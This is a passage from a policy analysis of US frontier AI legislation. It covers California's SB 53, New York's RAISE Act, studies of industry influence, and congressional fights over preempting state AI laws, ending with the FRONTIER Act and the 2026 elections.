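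The office is New York's main addition, and it can write rules, including new reporting requirements, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The office belongs to the department that supervises banks and insurers, which already pay for their own supervision in the same way. The 72-hour deadline runs from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, as in the department's 2017 cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. SB 1047 also had a 72-hour limit, so the deadline is weak evidence of borrowing from financial regulation, but the choice of agency did bring a financial regulator's practices into frontier AI law. There is no sign that banks or insurers asked for that choice.

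### Public duties, or promises a company can revise

Brookings presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate promises into duties that the public can check and the state can enforce. It acknowledges that much of the act codifies what large companies say they already do, but sees a benefit in holding all of them to those practices. A company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, not just embarrassment as in 2024.

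Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, considers the act a good first step but argues against making it the national standard. Nobody systematically checks whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act sets no minimum standard for a framework and doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group presented the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases as the remedy before New York removed the ban.

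Anthropic tested the last objection in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models, whatever its competitors did. That month it dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. SB 53 had been in force since January 1, and Anthropic's revenue was far above the act's $500 million threshold. The act did not prevent the change. At most it required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the company had already been publishing and explaining its revisions before any law required it.

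The act may not have covered the promise. SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it, but they can put their most demanding promises in other documents. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document as its SB 53 framework and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

The episode supports Americans for Responsible Innovation on the most important point, the promise to stop. Brookings' reading is still partly right, because a company is liable if it breaks its legal framework without revising it, and it must disclose any material revision within 30 days. But the same liability gives companies a reason to promise less. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a pledge to delay a release if a model passes a particular test than a pledge to consider appropriate measures. There is no evidence that this led Anthropic to change its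 policy, but lawyers at every large developer have presumably noticed the difference.

### Two studies of the developers' influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions about industry influence on AI policy. The experts, most of them American, were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

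Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Some experts worried that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's scaling policy and companies' 2023 promises to the White House, were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to codify their existing practices, which would save them new compliance costs and force competitors to adopt the same practices. Much of SB 53, which Newsom signed twenty months later, fits that description.

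Other answers fit the usual story of capture less well. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The majority feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One economist said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the table they showed may have prompted some of the answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no shared standard for judging whether a policy had gone wrong.

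Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used a different method and reached a more alarming conclusion, urging policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency. They listed 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and disregarding existing law. Two annotators then looked for those patterns in each of 100 news articles. The group's experts had collected 25 of these, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The annotators recorded 249 instances, most commonly efforts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

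The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose and how they labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles their experts had picked and in 3% of those from Reuters. Before discussion, the two annotators had recorded exactly the same patterns in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They resolved the differences together, an accepted method, but people outside the group might have resolved them differently. The researchers also count lobbying or a private meeting as a mechanism of capture whether or not the company got what it wanted. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot show what effect any of this had on regulation.

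Neither study could show that developers captured a particular clause of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Wei and colleagues finished their interviews around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Birhane and colleagues' articles end four months before he rewrote SB 53. Neither group compared successive drafts of a bill with what companies had requested. Useful evidence on the missing audit requirements would be a dated letter or meeting in which a developer asked for their deletion, and a legislator's account of why they were deleted. Reporters obtained such accounts about General Motors' driverless-taxi bills.

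### Whether the builders are the incumbents

OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers when record companies began to worry about AI, but by 2025 they were established compared with anyone who might train a frontier model after them. They and Google were the incumbents that mattered most to these statutes. Their frameworks and model reports supplied much of what the laws require, and their opposition to SB 1047 helped determine what the laws leave out.

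The developers' influence worked differently from the record companies'. They gained mostly by making rules lighter, which is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, though the evidence does not prove it. They did not ask California for a law against somebody else, and advocacy groups wrote to them more as targets than as partners. Neither act looks like Stigler's version of capture, in which firms use regulation to keep out rivals, because the $500 million test spares most new entrants the expensive duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

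Dickinson suggests one reason the builders' advantage may last. Legislators who know they do not understand a technology turn to people who do, and the dominant companies that provide this expertise have their own interests in the result. A record company could tell Tennessee's legislators how voice cloning affects singers, but in 2023 almost no one could have told California's legislators how to test a model for help with biological weapons except the companies that ran such tests.

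Older industries could still gain influence if governments create stronger AI regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a central regulator would attract pressure from schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, all of which AI threatens. SB 53 gave these industries little opportunity to apply such pressure, because no California agency can write new rules under it. New York's office can write rules, and it is in the same department as the regulators of banks and insurers. Banks and insurers are large customers of the frontier developers and would like the developers to carry more of the liability.

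## The fight in Congress over which state AI laws survive

Congress can override state AI laws, and since May 2025 Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to do so. Each time, they have had to decide which state laws to leave alone. Supporters of Tennessee's law for singers, Illinois's law for therapists and California's law on frontier models have therefore competed for exemptions in the same few federal texts.

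### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In December 2024, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, still favoured regulating AI one use at a time, such as in medical advice, over passing one general law, according to Center Forward (2026).

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have blocked most state rules of either kind for ten years. DLA Piper, a law firm, quotes the central clause, which would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill exempted laws that apply whether or not someone uses AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the bill's drafters added an exemption for criminal penalties before the vote. Obernolte supported the ban.

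Supporters of the ban put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants. His first version made states that regulated AI ineligible for a $42 billion broadband fund. The revised version applied only to a new $500 million fund (Insurance Journal, 2025).

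Divided equally, $500 million is $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily have refused. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the commerce secretary could reject a state's whole broadband plan unless the state accepted both the new money and the ban.

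### Five years, with a clause for singers

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican opposition. On June 25 she, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked the majority leader, John Thune, to drop the provision, and two days later her office said she would offer an amendment to remove it (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). On June 29 she instead made a deal with Cruz for a five-year ban that would let states keep certain laws.

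The new text listed the protected laws as examples of "generally applicable" ones, including laws on unfair business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But these laws were protected only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded within hours that the condition would probably defeat the exemption. They argued that the comma before the condition made it apply to every law on the list. An old publicity law that forbids putting anyone's face on a flour packet without consent burdens AI companies no more than printers. But the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI imitations, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A singer suing under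 the ELVIS Act would first have had to argue over whether it still applied.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the list only clarified what the exemption for general laws already covered. Arnold and Bullock have the better argument about the ELVIS Act, because a statute written for a new technology is hard to call general. Most of the laws that industries had obtained specifically for AI would have had the same problem.

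Blackburn withdrew on Monday. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She was open to preemption, but wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law first, and to override state laws with those.

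Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had killed it. He then withdrew the deal, and at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the whole ban. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only vote against.

### How much the music law mattered

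The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was going to lose, and other supporters presumably did the same. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and needed four Republicans to pass the amendment, because a tie would have defeated it. Before the deal, they had only Blackburn, Hawley and Paul.

Blackburn was therefore close to decisive, and Tennessee's music industry helps explain why she cared. In her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, she listed the ELVIS Act first among the state laws at risk. Arnold and Bullock thought the compromise text had been drafted specifically to address her concerns. The ELVIS Act had passed only fifteen months earlier, so policy feedback had quickly given her a state law to defend.

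The music law cannot explain the rest of the opposition to the ban, since Hawley and Paul do not represent Tennessee. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans worried about their own states' AI laws and about losing popular internet grants. By Blackburn's count, 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. One of those governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, celebrated the vote as the way to "take on big tech", according to The Markup (2025). WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to senators.

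The groups that attacked the compromise on its last day had little to do with music. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes statements from a coalition of more than 130 organisations, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the dockworkers' union and a road-safety group worried about state rules for self-driving cars. The most prominent entertainment group was the Writers Guild of America East, a union of screenwriters. The ban's opponents compiled the list and had reason to make the opposition look broad, but the individual statements are genuine.

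The timing supports the same conclusion. On Sunday, the deal listed likeness laws among its exemptions, and Blackburn praised it for protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". On Monday, after child-safety and consumer groups had rejected the deal, she abandoned it. The music industry's law was probably enough to win an exemption on paper, but defeating the ban took a much wider coalition.

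### The executive order and the White House's terms

Supporters of preemption tried other routes. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. In November, House Republicans looked for another bill to which they could attach a ban (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the annual defence bill, but the ban was not in its final text.

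On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order put legal and financial pressure on states. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states on the ground that their laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules. The Commerce Department had to list state laws it considered burdensome and could withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws.

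The order's exemptions applied only to that future bill. Trump's advisers were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI, but likeness laws were not exempt. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law, although doing so would have been politically awkward. When the Justice Department did go to court, it joined xAI's case against Colorado's act.

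In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework. The White House wanted states to stop regulating AI development but keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. It also suggested a federal rule on digital replicas, with exceptions for news and satire.

The administration later offered to back the NO FAKES bill, which would give record companies and performers a federal property right and has its own preemption clause. Their state laws are useful while Congress does nothing, but the federal right would serve them better, so they have no lasting reason to defend the states' power over AI in general.

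### What Obernolte and Trahan proposed

The next bills offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI or how companies offer it, and enforce their general laws.

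The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure that adds independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a state law and preempting it. Either way, the state's version would stop applying, although state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version.

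The federal rules closely copied the state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* matches them point by point, from the published safety framework to the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The federal draft also would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within a year and every six months after that. California had dropped audits from SB 53. The federal draft also counted some incidents that SB 53 excludes because they hurt nobody.

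The June draft would also bar anyone from suing auditors over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This would encourage firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

OpenAI had published its own blueprint two days before. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes it as proposing a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted the states to stay out of AI regulation, but it was now recommending their laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* offers a likely reason for the change. The state proposals that went furthest had failed, and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did.

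Safety groups objected to the preemption clause. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". States may require more than a federal floor, as most do with the minimum wage, but not more than a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

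The line between development and use was also hard to draw. A state might require a chatbot to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. A company could comply by adding a filter to its finished product, which plainly counts as use. But if the company had to retrain the model to make it respond reliably, it could argue that the state was regulating development. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expects chatbot laws to survive, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks courts would have to settle such cases one at a time.

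Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt a law useful to copyright owners, California's rule on training-data summaries, for both start-ups and large companies. The White House disliked strict duties on developers (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)), so the bill faced opposition from both directions.

### A narrower bill with an off switch

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the proposal and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, so California's training-data rule would probably survive. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, to support the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act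 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The bill sorts companies by spending as well as revenue.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each model; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly audit |
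| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous review by a licensed verifier |

A young lab with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1.2 billion on AI would count as large under the federal test but not under SB 53, because its revenue is below $500 million. Investors often fund frontier research long before customers do, so the federal test is probably better at finding the companies that matter.

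The July bill's most important new power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state has enacted anything comparable. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the company could challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

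It is unclear whether the existing duties in the California, New York and Illinois statutes would survive, because the summary describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but also names those statutes as the clause's targets. The summary lists no expiry date, so states might permanently lose the power to regulate a narrower subject than in the June draft.

### The Senate draft

In September, Cruz, Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government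 could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal to a federal court.

The senators had not settled how much power officials would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text, so nobody could check which state laws they meant to override. Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had proposed stopping state regulation with almost no federal rules to replace it. He had since accepted at least the outline of a law stricter than any state's.

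Congress did not act before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on electricity costs.

### Campaign money

AI companies and investors began organising for the elections eight weeks after the 99 to 1 vote. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants one national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state races. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

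Anthropic funded the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Frontier developers were paying for opposing advertisements on preemption, whereas Olson's theory treats a small industry as a group with a common interest.

The networks' early election results were mixed. In Illinois's Democratic primaries in March 2026, Leading the Future's Democratic committee backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won renomination. It is unclear whether the money decided any of these races, since both networks had reason to back candidates who were likely to win.

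By early December 2026, Congress had not passed general preemption of state AI laws, the law Leading the Future most wanted. Legislation is the clearest measure of what the campaign spending achieved, but the lack of a law does not mean the spending failed. Campaign money may matter more for what legislators avoid proposing than for who wins, and it was too early to see how the next Congress would behave.

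### After the elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a better chance of a federal standard with tougher oversight.

House plans changed within weeks of the vote. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The November plans would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules, making those rules a floor, as safety groups had asked in June. The July version, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse with this Congress on January 3. Trump wants the federal rules to be a ceiling and can veto whatever replaces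 the bill, so a Democratic majority that wants a floor will still have to bargain with him.

### Which laws each proposal spares

| Proposal | Likeness | Children | Consumer protection | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | General laws only | General laws and crimes only | General laws only | No |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Named, but subject to the burden test | Named, but subject to the burden test | Named, but subject to the burden test | No |
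| Executive order's request to Congress, December 2025 | Not named | Yes | Not named | No |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Not named; federal rule suggested | Yes | General laws | No |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, unless aimed at development | Yes, unless aimed at development | No; federal version for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No new state duties |
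| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | No |
| House plans, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if stronger than federal law |

State laws protecting children did at least as well as likeness laws, which suggests that an organised industry is not the best protection for a state law. The drafters of the Senate compromise, the executive order and the White House framework all singled out children for protection, but only the Senate drafters did the same for likeness. Parents and attorneys general have no product to sell, but few politicians want to vote against them. Once the bills were narrowed to the development of models, likeness laws survived because they concern how people use AI, and laws with no industry behind them survived for the same reason.

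Two other trades, social workers and carmakers, fit the idea only partly. The compromise had no exemption for laws that reserve work for licensed people, so a state that took the money could not have enforced a law like the one Illinois passed for therapists a month later. It did exempt laws whose main purpose was to streamline licensing or permits for AI, which might have protected much of Michigan's law on driverless cars. Both trades were organised, but only the carmakers had asked for a law that helped AI spread.

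Whether an organised industry opposed a state law seems to have mattered more. Most of the proposals would displace the laws that bind frontier developers, who are few, rich and mostly in favour of a single national rule. The evidence is thin, because the same handful of politicians wrote most of these eight proposals and copied from one another.

Displacing state AI laws would not erase what the states wrote. The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor is a Republican, keeps the compute threshold that California copied from President Biden's executive order, along with the casualty and damage figures California uses to define a catastrophe.
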